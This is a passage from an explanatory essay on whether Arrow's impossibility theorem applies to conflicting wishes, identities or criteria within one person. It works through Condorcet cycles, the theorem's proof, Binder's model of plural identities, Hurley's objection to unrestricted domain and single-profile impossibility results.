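# Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply to the parts of one mind?

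## Arrow's theorem and how it might apply to one mind

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' views into one decision. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it as a graduate student, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), and published it in 1950 and 1951. The theorem concerns rules that combine several rankings of the same options into one overall ranking. Arrow listed a few conditions that such a rule should meet and proved that no rule meets all of them when there are three or more options.

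Arrow was thinking of voters, but a single person also seems to merge several rankings into one when she wants different things from the same choice, such as money and free time. Some economists and philosophers have therefore asked whether the theorem also applies to individual minds. If it does, a person with conflicting wishes cannot rank her options consistently by a rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, unless one wish always overrides the rest. In place of voters, a mind has parts. A part is anything inside one person that a theorist treats as having its own ranking of the options, such as a criterion, a drive, a mental mechanism, an identity, or the person's self at a particular time.

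### Condorcet's cycle in one person

Suppose that a woman has three job offers, A, B and C. Job A pays best, job B is the most interesting, and job C leaves her the most free time. Her three wishes rank the offers like this:

| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for money | A | B | C |
| Curiosity | B | C | A |
| Wish for free time | C | A | B |

She might try to decide by counting, so that one job beats another if more of her wishes favour it. Money and free time favour A over B, so A beats B by two to one. Money and curiosity favour B over C, so B beats C. But curiosity and free time favour C over A, so C beats A. Her overall preferences therefore form a cycle with no favourite job, even though she would have a clear favourite if she considered any one wish alone.

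The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, described this pattern among voters in 1785. Arrow opened his argument in the 1950 paper *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* with the same three rankings, held by three voters who must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war.

A cycle leaves the woman without a best option. It also makes her decision depend on the order in which she compares the jobs, because nothing about the jobs or her wishes determines which one wins. If she compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, B wins but then loses to A. If she starts with A and C, C wins but then loses to B.

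Unequal weights do not help much. If curiosity and free time count for one vote each and money counts for more than one, A still beats B and B still beats C. As long as money counts for less than two votes, C also beats A, so the cycle remains. At exactly two votes A and C tie, which is no better, because A should rank above C if it beats B and B beats C. Above two votes the cycle disappears and she ranks the jobs ABC, but money then outweighs the other two wishes combined on every question.

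Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda studied particular voting methods of this kind, whereas Arrow considered all possible methods at once.

### The framework and the conditions

An ordering, in Arrow's sense, is a ranking that compares every pair of options, allows ties and contains no cycle. There are 13 orderings of three jobs: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three tie. A profile lists one ordering for each part. With three parts there are 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, and the table above shows one of them. An aggregation rule turns each admissible profile into one overall preference.

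List points out in *Social Choice Theory* that an aggregation rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions that anyone follows. So the woman has a rule if her overall preference depends in some fixed way on how her wishes rank the jobs, even if she holds no vote in her head and doesn't know that she has parts. If the output must be an ordering, each of the 2,197 profiles can have any of 13 outputs, so Arrow's theorem covers 13 to the power of 2,197 rules, a number with 2,448 digits.

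The inputs contain only rankings. A profile records that curiosity ranks B above C, but not by how much, or whether curiosity favours B more strongly than the wish for money favours A. Arrow left this information out because he thought it meaningless to add one person's satisfaction to another's.

His conditions have a reading for voters and a reading for parts.

| Condition | Among voters | Among the parts of one person |
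|---|---|---|
| Orderings as inputs | Every voter compares all the options, with ties allowed, and has no cycle. | Every part compares all the jobs, with ties allowed, and has no cycle. |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every profile that the voters' rankings could form. | The rule gives a result however each wish might rank the jobs. |
| Pareto condition | If every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does society. | If every wish strictly favours job A over job B, the woman prefers A to B. |
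| Arrow's independence condition | Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y. | The woman's ranking of A and B depends only on how her wishes rank A and B, and not on where they place C. |
| Ordering as output | Society compares all the options and has no cycle. | The woman compares all the jobs and has no cycle. |
| No dictator | No voter's strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others prefer. | No wish's strict preferences always become the woman's, whatever the other wishes favour. |

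None of this requires a rule to treat the parts equally. Money can count for more than curiosity, as long as it does not always win.

The independence condition is the hardest to grasp, but an example of a rule that breaks it helps. Borda proposed giving each option points for its place in each ranking. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the woman's jobs tie at six points each. Now suppose she learns that job A has shorter hours than she thought, and her wish for free time changes from CAB to ACB. Job A rises to seven points, B stays at six and C falls to five, so she now prefers A to B, where before she was indifferent. Yet each wish still ranks A and B in the same order. Only free time's ranking of A and C has changed, and under Arrow's condition that must not affect her overall comparison of A and B.

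Arrow's condition, which concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options, is usually called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The same name is used for menu consistency, which requires the choice between x and y to stay the same when a third option is added or removed and preferences don't change. Part of the confusion goes back to Arrow, who illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the poll. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is natural to suppose that such a death shortens the list of candidates without changing anyone's preferences.

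"Dictator" is also a technical term, and a dictator in this sense need not control anything. The encyclopedia gives the example of Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and sits on a committee of three, where he always adopts the ranking of whoever is closest to him. Under majority voting he is never on the losing side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows. The example works because profiles in which Zelig stands alone can never occur. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator prevails even when everyone else wants the opposite, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. The woman's wish for money would therefore be a dictator only if it prevailed in every profile in which it has a strict preference, and her taking job A is not enough to show that.

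Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule meets all the conditions in the table when there are at least three options and a finite number of parts, two or more. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau pointed out a mistake in Arrow's first statement of the theorem, according to *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem* (Cato, 2013). Arrow corrected the mistake in 1963, and the conditions in the table follow the corrected version.

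### The proof

The usual proof is based on which sets of parts can settle a comparison between two options. A set of parts is decisive over x against y if the whole person prefers x to y whenever every member of the set strictly prefers x to y, whatever the remaining parts prefer. A set is decisive if this holds for every pair of options.

The Pareto condition means that the set of all parts is decisive, and the non-dictatorship condition means that no part is decisive alone. The proof starts with the set of all parts and repeatedly shrinks it, keeping it decisive, until only one part, the dictator, remains.

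The argument first needs to show that power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Let G be a set of the woman's parts, and suppose only that she prefers A to B whenever every member of G prefers A to B and every part outside G prefers B to A. Now take a profile in which the members of G rank the jobs ABC, while each part outside G puts B on top and ranks A and C in any order. Because the domain is unrestricted, the rule must give a result here. The woman prefers A to B by the assumption about G, and B to C by the Pareto condition, since every part prefers B to C. Her overall preference is an ordering, so she prefers A to C.

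The independence condition extends this result beyond the one profile, because her ranking of A and C can depend only on how her parts rank A and C. The members of G prefer A to C, and the other parts could have ranked that pair in any way. So she prefers A to C whenever the members of G do, which means that G is decisive over A against C.

A similar profile shows that G is also decisive for C against B. Let the members of G rank the jobs CAB, and let each of the others rank A last and B and C in either order. All parts prefer C to A, so the woman does too. She prefers A to B by the assumption about G, and therefore C to B. G is now decisive for A against C and for C against B. Applying the same two steps to these new pairs shows that G is decisive for B against C, C against A and B against A, and also for A against B whatever the outside parts prefer, so G is decisive over every pair.

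The other half of the proof shows that any decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller decisive set. Endriss (2011), in *Logic and Social Choice Theory*, proves this with Condorcet's profile, the same pattern of rankings as in the job example. Suppose money and curiosity are decisive together. Both rank B above C, so the woman prefers B to C. The next step depends on how she ranks A and C.

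She may prefer A to C, even though only money favors A and both curiosity and free time favor C. If she does, then by independence she prefers A to C in every profile where only money favors A over C. By the spreading result, money is then decisive over all pairs.

If instead she does not prefer A to C, then C is at least as good as A for her, because her overall preference is an ordering and so compares every pair. She prefers B to C, so she also prefers B to A. But only curiosity ranks B above A, so by the same reasoning as before, curiosity alone is decisive.

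Either way, one of the two wishes alone has the power that they had together. For a larger decisive set, the proof divides the set into two groups and gives the first group the ranking ABC, the second BCA, and all parts outside the set CAB. One of the two groups is then decisive. The Pareto condition makes the set of all parts decisive, and repeating the division from there leads, after finitely many steps, to a single decisive part. That part is a dictator, which the last condition in the table rules out.

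The shrinking step of the proof needs a stronger assumption about the woman's overall preference than the spreading step does. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, notes that power can spread as long as her strict preferences are transitive, meaning that if she strictly prefers x to y and y to z, she strictly prefers x to z. The shrinking step also requires her ties to be transitive, because it relies on the inference from "B is better than C" and "C is at least as good as A" to "B is better than A". Someone who thinks a rational person's ties need not be transitive can therefore reject the shrinking step.

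The argument uses only a few kinds of profile, so it would survive if some of the 2,197 were impossible. To block it, a critic of unrestricted domain has to show that those kinds cannot arise. The appeal to independence relies on the inputs being bare rankings. If the strength of a wish could count, two situations might have the same rankings of A and C but different strengths of preference, and the woman could reasonably prefer A in one and C in the other. The result from one profile would then not carry over to the next.

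The theorem also requires at least three options and a finite number of parts. With only two job offers, there is no third job through which power could spread, and Endriss notes that majority rule, with a fixed way of breaking ties, then meets all the conditions. With infinitely many parts, the deciding group might keep shrinking forever, and rules without a dictator exist, though few people would say that anyone has infinitely many wishes.

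The more recent *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* shows that, given independence and an unrestricted domain, rationality requirements on the overall preference correspond to principles about which groups are decisive. For one person, this would mean that the more consistent her overall preferences have to be, the fewer ways there are to divide power among her parts.

### From voters to parts

The proof of Arrow's theorem refers to orderings, sets of orderings and a rule, not to persons, so it is valid whether the orderings belong to citizens, committee members or wishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "a theorem is a theorem", whatever interpretation someone gives to its symbols. This is the main reason it is tempting to apply the theorem to the parts of one mind.

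A second attraction of applying the theorem to one mind is that Arrow took his standard of rationality from the theory of the individual consumer, who ranks all the alternatives once and then picks the highest one available. In 1950 he asked whether a society could be rational in that sense. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to collective choice without warrant. This objection has much less force for one mind, because the output is an individual's preference. The difficulty is with the inputs. Arrow could assume that each voter has an ordering because economists generally assumed this of persons, but there was no established view of whether a part of a mind, such as a wish for free time, has one.

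Arrow assumed that each voter has an ordering. If that ordering is itself the product of several wishes, and the theorem applies to those wishes, then his assumption is in doubt.

Theorists have long put other things in the place of Arrow's voters. Three years after Arrow's book, May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, did so with the criteria behind one person's preferences. *Plural identities and preference formation* applies slightly altered versions of Arrow's conditions to one agent's several values or identities, which may leave some options unranked. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, describes uses of the theorem in the philosophy of science and engineering. The philosopher Samir Okasha treated accuracy, simplicity and other virtues of scientific theories as the voters, and in engineering, a single engineer may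 have to rank designs by several criteria.

Gaertner's engineering example shows that Condorcet's pattern can arise when one person applies ordinary criteria. An engineer compares four designs of increasing power, a, b, c and d. They rank abcd by weight, cbda by power-to-weight ratio, and dabc by cost. Without c, the three rankings become abd, bda and dab. These have the same form as the woman's rankings of her job offers, and majority rule over the criteria produces the same cycle. The example does not prove that Arrow's theorem applies to the engineer, because the theorem assumes an unrestricted domain and this is only one troublesome profile.

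The proof shows that the theorem is valid but not whether it applies, because it establishes only what follows if the conditions hold. In the debates that Gaertner surveys, people accepted the proof but disagreed about which condition to give up. Michael Morreau rejected unrestricted domain for the choice between scientific theories. Marcel Weber was willing to let one virtue, fruitfulness, be a dictator. Okasha preferred to allow richer information than rankings. Clive Dym and his colleagues recommended that engineers use a method equivalent to Borda's, which violates independence.

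A similar choice exists for minds, but the reasons must differ from those Arrow gave for societies. He called his conditions value judgments, which express the sovereignty of citizens and their rationality. Citizens have a claim to influence how they are governed, but it is not obvious that a wish for money has a claim to influence anything. List remarks that the lessons of the theorem depend partly on what an aggregation rule represents, and that the restriction to rankings is easier to defend for voting than for judgments of welfare. A ballot may have room only for a ranking, but that reason for the restriction does not apply to wishes.

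So each condition must be either true of a mind or desirable in one. If every condition except the ban on dictators is true of the woman, then one of her parts is in fact a dictator, whether she knows it or not. If the conditions are instead ones that a rational person should want her own deliberation to meet, the theorem shows that it cannot meet them all. If one of them is neither true of her nor worth wanting, the theorem is still valid but gives no reason for concern about her.

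Even where the theorem applies, the woman may still be able to choose a job. Arrow noted that the voting paradox need not occur. He proved that every rule breaks some condition somewhere among the possible profiles, and this may happen in a profile she never faces. For the rankings she actually has, a rule can return ABC, or a three-way tie, without a cycle.

To find out whether the theorem applies to a given mind, one has to ask the following questions roughly in order, because it is hard to say what a part could have preferred before knowing what the part is.

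1. What are the parts, and does each of them rank all the options without a cycle?
2. Could the same parts have ranked the same options differently? The philosopher Susan Hurley has denied this for moral values, and if she is right, unrestricted domain is out of place there.
3. Is it possible to say that one part's preference is stronger than another's? If it is, the overall preference can draw on more than rankings.
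4. Does a mind meet the Pareto condition, Arrow's independence condition and the ban on dictators, or should it?
5. Does a person need a complete ranking without cycles in order to act?
6. Do people's choices show the cycles and other irregularities that a conflict among parts would lead one to expect?

Two other claims about the unity of a person could be true even if Arrow's theorem had no bearing on minds, so they need separate treatment. The first is that people are too inconsistent over time to count as single agents. An agent here is something whose behaviour can be explained by one set of beliefs and preferences. The second claim is that a single agent can hold contradictory beliefs and still act as a single agent.

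## Which parts of a mind could count as voters

Parts of a mind can count as Arrow's voters only if each has an ordering of the options. The parts must also be distinct, because one wish under two names should not count twice. The main candidates are criteria, drives, modules and social identities, and some meet these requirements much better than others. A person's selves at different times are also candidates, but they raise the question of whether she is one agent over time.

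### Criteria and drives

A criterion that gives each option a number easily qualifies as a voter. If job A pays $90,000, job B $80,000 and job C $70,000, the salaries rank all three jobs, and the ranking cannot contain a cycle because it follows the order of the numbers. Salary qualifies because the woman cares about it and it ranks the jobs, whether or not anything in her brain corresponds to her wish for money.

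Many values have no numerical measure. One job may be interesting because of its subject and another because of the people, and the woman may be unable to say which is more interesting. This differs from a tie, because a slightly better project at one job would break a tie, but she may still be unable to compare the jobs after that improvement. Her curiosity leaves the pair unranked, so it does not have an ordering in Arrow's sense.

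Criteria can also overlap. Suppose the woman divides her wish for free time into wishes for short days, long holidays and free weekends, and all three rank the jobs CAB. Under majority rule, C now beats A four to one, A beats B four to one, and C beats B three to two. The cycle disappears and C wins, although neither the jobs nor her concerns have changed. Arrow's theorem covers five parts as well as three, but only if the new wishes could rank the jobs differently from one another. If they always agree, unrestricted domain fails, and it makes more sense to count them as one part.

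Drives such as hunger and fear rank fewer things. Hunger may favour a meal over a walk, but it ranks the three jobs only if they differ in some way related to food. If a drive pulls a person towards each of several options, with a single strength for each, those strengths order the options just as salaries do. The ordering may change once the person eats, so anyone who treats hunger as a part has to specify a time.

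### Modules

Some modules have no preferences. A module that recognises faces, for example, takes in an image and identifies the person in it. It does not rank options such as job offers, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it.

S. Abu Turab Rizvi applied social choice theory to mental modules in 2001. Vienneau (2008) explains in *How Individuals Can Choose, Even Though They Do Not Maximize Utility* that Rizvi replaced society's ranking with one person's ranking, and each voter's ranking with an influence on that person's ranking. This reminds Vienneau of the modular minds in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. Vienneau infers from Arrow's theorem that people do not in general maximise utility, meaning that there may be no set of numbers that represents all their preferences.

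But something can influence a choice without ranking the options. Tiredness affects the woman's choice if it stops her from reading the third contract, though it does not rank the jobs. A module that draws her attention to whichever offer arrived last does not rank them either. Vienneau's inference works only for modules that evaluate, and only if each compares all the options.

The word "subagent" can obscure the same difference. Kaj Sotala uses it for components of a mind that act independently and may have their own goals and beliefs. He says they may also be more passive, such as sets of beliefs that one system accesses one at a time. A set of beliefs can influence a choice without ranking the options.

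### Social identities

Social identities more plausibly have preferences of their own. Davis discusses the idea that a person's different selves are her social identities. A woman might prefer one job as a lawyer, another as a mother and a third as a Catholic.

Experiments give this some support. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves* (2010), researchers reminded participants of one of their social identities, and the participants' choices shifted to fit it. The shift occurred only in people who held that identity and identified with it, which suggests that the reminder alone did not cause it. Participants were also less satisfied with what they had chosen if a different identity was salient when they evaluated or consumed it.

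These results do not show that any identity ranks every option, or that several identities contribute to the same choice. The identity active at the time may decide alone. The woman's choice could then change with whatever she had just been reminded of, even if each identity's ranking stayed the same. No aggregation rule based on those rankings could produce such choices, because it would give the same result whenever the rankings were the same.

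### Binder's model

In *Plural identities and preference formation* (2014), the philosopher Constanze Binder models identities that rank only some of the options. She revised it slightly for a 2019 book chapter. Her model includes only the identities a person identifies with, not those that other people ascribe to them.

An identity can leave two options unranked because they are incomparable from that standpoint, as when a parent refuses to rank her child against a sum of money. It can also leave them unranked because it is irrelevant to the choice, as a religion may be to the choice between two cars. Binder finds such gaps more plausible for identities, reasons and values than for criteria.

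Each identity has a strict partial ordering instead of the kind of ordering Arrow used. It contains no ties and may leave pairs unranked, but if it places x above y and y above z, it also places x above z. There are 19 such rankings of three jobs. One ranks no pairs, six rank one pair, six rank two and six rank all three. The person's overall preference may also leave pairs unranked.

Binder starts with four conditions on how the overall preference depends on the identities.

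| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | There is a result for every profile of partial orderings. |
| Transitivity | If the person prefers x to y and y to z overall, she also prefers x to z. |
| Minimal identity decisiveness | For each pair of options, some identity settles the comparison, in either direction, whenever no other identity ranks that pair. |
| Monotonicity | If the person prefers x to y, she continues to do so as long as every identity that placed x above y still does, and no identity that left the pair unranked now places y above x. |

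Monotonicity includes Arrow's independence condition, since it applies whenever the identities keep their rankings of x and y, whatever happens to other options. Together with minimal identity decisiveness, it also implies the Pareto condition, because if one identity can decide how a pair is ranked when the others express no preference, its ranking still holds when the others agree with it.

Binder proves that, with at least two identities and three options, these conditions make one identity an extreme kind of dictator. The person prefers x to y whenever that identity does, and has no preference between them whenever that identity leaves them unranked. Under Arrow's kind of dictator, other parts can still break ties. If the woman's identity as a lawyer is a dictator in Binder's sense and does not rank two jobs, she cannot prefer the one nearer her children's school, even if all her other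 identities favour it.

The proof begins with pairs that only one identity ranks. Suppose the lawyer identity settles A against B when no other identity ranks that pair, the maternal identity likewise settles B against C, and the Catholic identity settles C against A. If the lawyer identity ranks only A above B, the maternal identity only B above C, and the Catholic identity only C above A, then the woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. One identity must therefore settle at least two of the three pairs, and transitivity then gives it the third.

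Suppose this is the lawyer identity. It also prevails when all the other identities oppose it. Suppose it ranks the jobs ACB, while every other identity places B above A and leaves C unranked. Only the lawyer identity compares C with anything, so the woman prefers A to C and C to B. By transitivity, she prefers A to B. By monotonicity, she does so in every profile in which the lawyer identity places A above B.

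The gaps spread by a similar argument. Suppose the lawyer identity leaves A and B unranked, but the woman prefers A to B because of her other identities. Now suppose all the rankings of A and B stay the same, the lawyer identity places C above A, and no identity ranks C against B. The woman still prefers A to B and now prefers C to A, so she must prefer C to B. But Binder shows separately that, under her conditions, a person has no preference between two options if none of the person's identities ranks them. The woman therefore cannot have preferred A to B.

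If the woman lets her most important identity decide the comparisons it can and passes the rest to the next identity, her preferences can form a cycle when the identities' orderings are partial. This never happens with the complete orderings Arrow assumes. For example, suppose the lawyer identity ranks only C above A, and the maternal identity ranks job A first, B second and C third. The woman then prefers C to A, A to B and B to C.

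Binder's second result concerns a more equal division of power. It uses a condition Binder calls identity decisiveness, under which any identity settles a comparison whenever it is the only one to rank the pair. With two or more identities and at least four options, this condition is incompatible with an unrestricted domain, even if the overall preference only has to avoid cycles. Suppose there is also a job D. The lawyer identity ranks A above B and C above D, and the maternal identity ranks B above C and D above A. The woman then prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. A cycle can therefore arise in this model even when the identities do not disagree about any pair.

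Binder avoids these impossibilities by restricting the domain. One of her restrictions, Value Overlap, is inspired by a condition that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for voters. Sen's condition holds if any three options include one that all the voters concerned agree is not best, or not worst, or not in the middle. The woman's original wishes violate it, because each job comes first once, second once and third once. Value Overlap admits only profiles for which majority rule gives a transitive overall preference.

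Her possibility proof also relies on Value Consistency, which requires that for any three options x, y and z, if some identity places x above y and some identity places y above z, then at least one identity places x above z. The four-job example violates this because no identity ranks A against C. Where Value Consistency holds, the woman can prefer x to y whenever at least one identity does and none prefers y to x. This rule satisfies identity decisiveness and monotonicity, and no identity is a dictator.

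The rule is also transitive. Suppose the woman prefers A to B and B to C. Then some identity places A above B and some identity places B above C, so by Value Consistency some identity places A above C. If any identity placed C above A, then some identity would also place C above B, again by Value Consistency, since some identity places A above B. But no identity places C above B, because she prefers B to C. So no identity places C above A, and she prefers A to C.

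This solution removes the cycle but may not help her choose a job. Her three original wishes satisfy Value Consistency because, for any two jobs, at least one wish favours each. But since her wishes conflict over every pair, the rule gives her no preference between any two jobs.

The model also allows identities to be defined narrowly or broadly. Buddhism and Christianity can be separate identities, and one person can have both, or religion can be a single identity with a single ranking, in which case no one can be a Buddhist and a Christian at once. Narrow definitions make a dictator less plausible, because one very specific concern would then settle everything it ranks. Binder credits David Kelsey with a similar observation about narrowly defined objectives.

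### Parts made of parts

Both Arrow and Binder assume that the parts' own rankings have no cycles. But the woman's curiosity may combine several concerns, such as the subject of the work, its variety and the company of clever colleagues. If these rank the jobs in Condorcet's pattern and curiosity follows the majority, curiosity has a cycle and cannot be one of Arrow's voters. If curiosity does have an ordering, that needs explaining, just as the woman's own ordering did.

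By Arrow's theorem, either one of curiosity's concerns is its dictator, or curiosity combines its concerns by a rule that breaks one of the other conditions. If curiosity is the woman's dictator and the subject of the work is curiosity's dictator, then the subject is also the woman's dictator and settles every comparison in which it has a strict preference.

The regress ends if some parts have orderings without having to combine others. Salary is such a part, and so is a drive whose pull has one strength for each option. Dividing the mind indefinitely does not help. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a paper on minds in many kinds of living system, observes that anyone who zooms in far enough on a decision finds only "dumb mechanism". A single ion channel, for example, cannot rank jobs. Arrow's theorem therefore needs parts that are simple enough to have orderings without combining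 others, but complex enough to have orderings at all.

A related regress arises for theories that explain a person's decisions by a decision-maker inside her. In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, the cognitive neuroscientist Tom James objects that an inner controller would need another controller inside it, and so on without end. This is a problem if we imagine the parts as little people, each as capable as the whole person, but not if the parts are simpler than the person. An aggregation rule also needs no controller.

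### Behaviour and mechanism

James objects more generally that people's behaviour may fit a description in terms of decisions even though the brain contains no separate process of deciding. He compares this to a robot with a few simple sensory and motor modules that moves along walls as though it had a strategy. The robot has no system for making decisions, and its apparent strategy results from the way its modules respond to its surroundings. Similarly, someone who says that part of her wants job A may be describing her hesitation accurately without identifying anything in her brain that wants job A.

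Formal models strengthen this worry. It is easy to find parts that fit a person's behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence that the parts exist. According to *Why Subagents?*, a committee that needs unanimous agreement can represent any consistent preferences. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that multi-self models typically have no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves.

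It matters for Arrow's theorem whether the parts of a mind have rankings of their own. His conditions concern what a woman choosing between jobs, for example, would prefer if her parts ranked the jobs differently. If the parts are only a convenient description of the choices she has made, there may be no fact about what they would otherwise have ranked first, or what she would then have chosen.

One reply is that choices are not the only evidence about how a mind works. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice and drop all reference to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him. Researchers can also study how a mind is structured from brain injuries, reaction times and reports of regret. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury while much of their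 other vision survives, which suggests, without any evidence from their choices, that face recognition has a separate mechanism. James's own example supports this reply. He knows the robot has no decision-making system because he knows how it was built, and its behaviour alone would have suggested that it had one.

Evolution may also have favoured minds made up of real subagents. If each part of a system has consistent preferences, and the system changes course only when no part objects, small changes to the parts will not make it waste resources by cycling between options. A system without such parts might become inconsistent after almost any mutation. This argument is a conjecture, and it does not identify any particular part of a human mind as a subagent.

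Looking inside the brain does not automatically settle which parts count as voters either. In *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions*, James argues that the "neural mechanisms" of current decision neuroscience merely reflect the mental phenomena they are supposed to explain. A researcher who labels some brain activity "curiosity" because it accompanies curious choices has not yet found a part that ranks jobs. She would also have to show how the activity differs between jobs, and that changing it changes the choice.

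Grayot (2019), in *From selves to systems*, argues that models with several agents in one person do not make clear whether those agents are selves, which belong to the person's own conflicts, or systems, which belong to her brain. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Face recognition, for example, is a well-supported system, but it has no preferences about jobs. A social identity may have such preferences, but the experiments on evoked identities do not show that it corresponds to a separate system in the brain. Criteria such as salary mostly avoid this difficulty, because they rank the jobs however the brain works, provided that the woman cares about them.

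## Whether the parts could have ranked the options differently

Arrow required an aggregation rule to handle every possible profile because he imagined someone choosing the rule before learning the voters' preferences, which could turn out to be anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's argument that, even when we know what people prefer, we can justify a procedure only by considering what it would have produced if they had preferred something else.

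Both reasons assume that the voters could have had other preferences, and Arrow accepted that this is sometimes false. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own slice, the rule doesn't have to cover cases where someone wants a smaller slice. Unrestricted domain therefore suits the woman with three job offers only if each of her wishes could have ranked the jobs in any of the 13 possible ways, however her other wishes ranked them.

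### Hurley's objection

Susan Hurley held that a moral criterion can rank a set of options in only one way, although a person can change her mind about them. She discussed the problem in an article, *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985), and in *Natural reasons* (1989), a book that compares the structure of a personality with that of a society.

Suppose a man can tell his friend the truth about her novel, avoid the subject, or lie. By the standard of honesty, telling the truth ranks first and lying ranks last. A voter can switch parties and still be the same voter, but a standard that ranked lying first would not be honesty. A profile in which honesty ranks lying first is therefore impossible, and a rule for combining the man's values need not cover it.

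The criterion "more pay is better" is rigid in the same way. With salaries of $90,000, $80,000 and $70,000, it can only rank the jobs ABC. If employer C raised its offer to $100,000, C would rank first, but whether this counts as a change in the ranking depends on what the options are. If an option is a job at a particular salary, the improved offer is a new option, and the old ones keep their places. If the option is working for employer C, whatever the salary, the same option has moved from last place to first. This second description is more natural when the woman has to choose before she knows what the jobs will pay. Her criterion stays the same, but its ranking of the employers depends on salaries that could have been different.

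Hurley's objection does not fit curiosity or hunger. The woman may find job B the most interesting on Monday, then read about employer A's research on Tuesday and find job A more interesting. The jobs have not changed, and it would be odd to say that she now has a different curiosity. Hunger's ranking of meals and walks changes after every meal, but it is still hunger because it is defined by its connection with the body's need for food, not by any particular ranking.

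Even if the parts' rankings can change, unrestricted domain also requires every combination of rankings to be possible. Hunger may never rank an empty plate above a full one. If tiredness makes undemanding jobs more attractive both to her curiosity and to her wish for free time, the two rankings will shift together, and some combinations may never occur.

Some voters are also less flexible than Hurley's contrast suggests. Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, points out that someone with strong religious beliefs might be unable to hold other preferences on matters of faith without becoming a different person. A social identity could be rigid for a similar reason. If Church doctrine defines the woman's identity as a Catholic, that identity allows only one ranking of some options, but if it consists of whatever she associates with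 being a Catholic, it can change as she does.

If only money's ranking is fixed, 169 of the 2,197 profiles remain. If all three rankings are fixed, only one profile remains. Arrow's independence condition then rules nothing out, because it compares the results of different profiles.

### Impossibility with a single profile

The economist Paul Samuelson raised a similar objection in 1967, long before Hurley. He argued that Arrow's many profiles were irrelevant to welfare economics because it starts from one given set of preferences. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, replied with impossibility theorems that need only one profile. Feldman and Serrano give two simple versions of such theorems in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*.

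They use neutrality in place of independence. Neutrality means that if every part ranks w against z exactly as it ranks x against y, then the person must rank w against z as she ranks x against y.

The version for two parts states that the following conditions are incompatible:

- The overall preference is an ordering.
- If at least one part prefers x to y and no part prefers y to x, the person prefers x to y. This is a stronger form of the Pareto condition.
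- The overall preference is neutral.
- There are three options x, y and z such that both parts prefer x to y, but they disagree about x and z and also about y and z.
- Neither part is a dictator.

For example, the woman's wish for money ranks the jobs ABC and her wish for free time ranks them CAB. Both favour A over B, so she prefers A to B. Money also favours A over C and B over C, while free time favours C in both cases. By neutrality, she must therefore treat the two pairs alike. She cannot be indifferent about both, because A and B would then tie with C and therefore with each other. So one wish must win both comparisons. By neutrality it also wins every other comparison on which the two wishes disagree, and by the Pareto condition it wins whenever the other wish is indifferent, which makes it a dictator.

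For two or more parts, Feldman and Serrano return to the ordinary Pareto condition but strengthen neutrality. If the person prefers x to y, she must also prefer w to z whenever every part that prefers x to y also prefers w to z, and every part that prefers z to w also prefers y to x. In other words, if x beats y, then w must beat z when w has all the supporters x had and no opponents x didn't have.

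This theorem also requires more disagreement among the parts. A set of parts is decisive if the preferences its members share always become the person's. For every decisive set with two or more members, there must be options x, y and z that some members rank zxy (from best to worst), the other members rank xyz, and every part outside the set ranks yzx.

By Feldman and Serrano's own definition, Condorcet's pattern on three options does not meet this requirement, though they remark that it does. The Pareto condition makes the set of all three wishes decisive, but no job beats another on every wish. The woman can rank A, B and C as tied and still meet all the other conditions.

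Adding a fourth job rules out a tie between A and B. Suppose job D pays worst, leaves the least free time, and is more interesting than A but less interesting than B or C. Money then ranks the jobs ABCD, curiosity BCDA, and free time CABD, as in a four-option example from Feldman and Serrano. All three wishes rank B above D, so the woman prefers B to D. Money and free time rank A above both B and D, while curiosity ranks A below both. If A tied with B, it would therefore also tie with D, and then B would tie with D. But she prefers B to D, so she must have a strict preference between A and B.

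If she prefers B to A, curiosity prevails against both other wishes, and by the strengthened neutrality condition it prevails on every pair of options. If she prefers A to B, there are two possibilities. If she also prefers A to C, money prevails alone, because only money favours A over C. If she does not, then C is at least as good as A and therefore better than B, although only free time favours C over B. One wish is therefore a dictator in every case. Parks's theorem would require at least 27 options for a similar conclusion about three parts.

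A dictator in a single profile is less alarming than one in Arrow's theorem, because it is only a part whose strict preferences all match the person's in the one profile there is. If money is the dictator here, the woman ranks the four jobs by pay, which many people do without feeling that their other wishes don't matter. Feldman and Serrano give the example of a five-member committee in which three members have identical preferences. Under majority rule all three are dictators in this sense, though no member has reason to complain.

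### A trivial choice and a grave one

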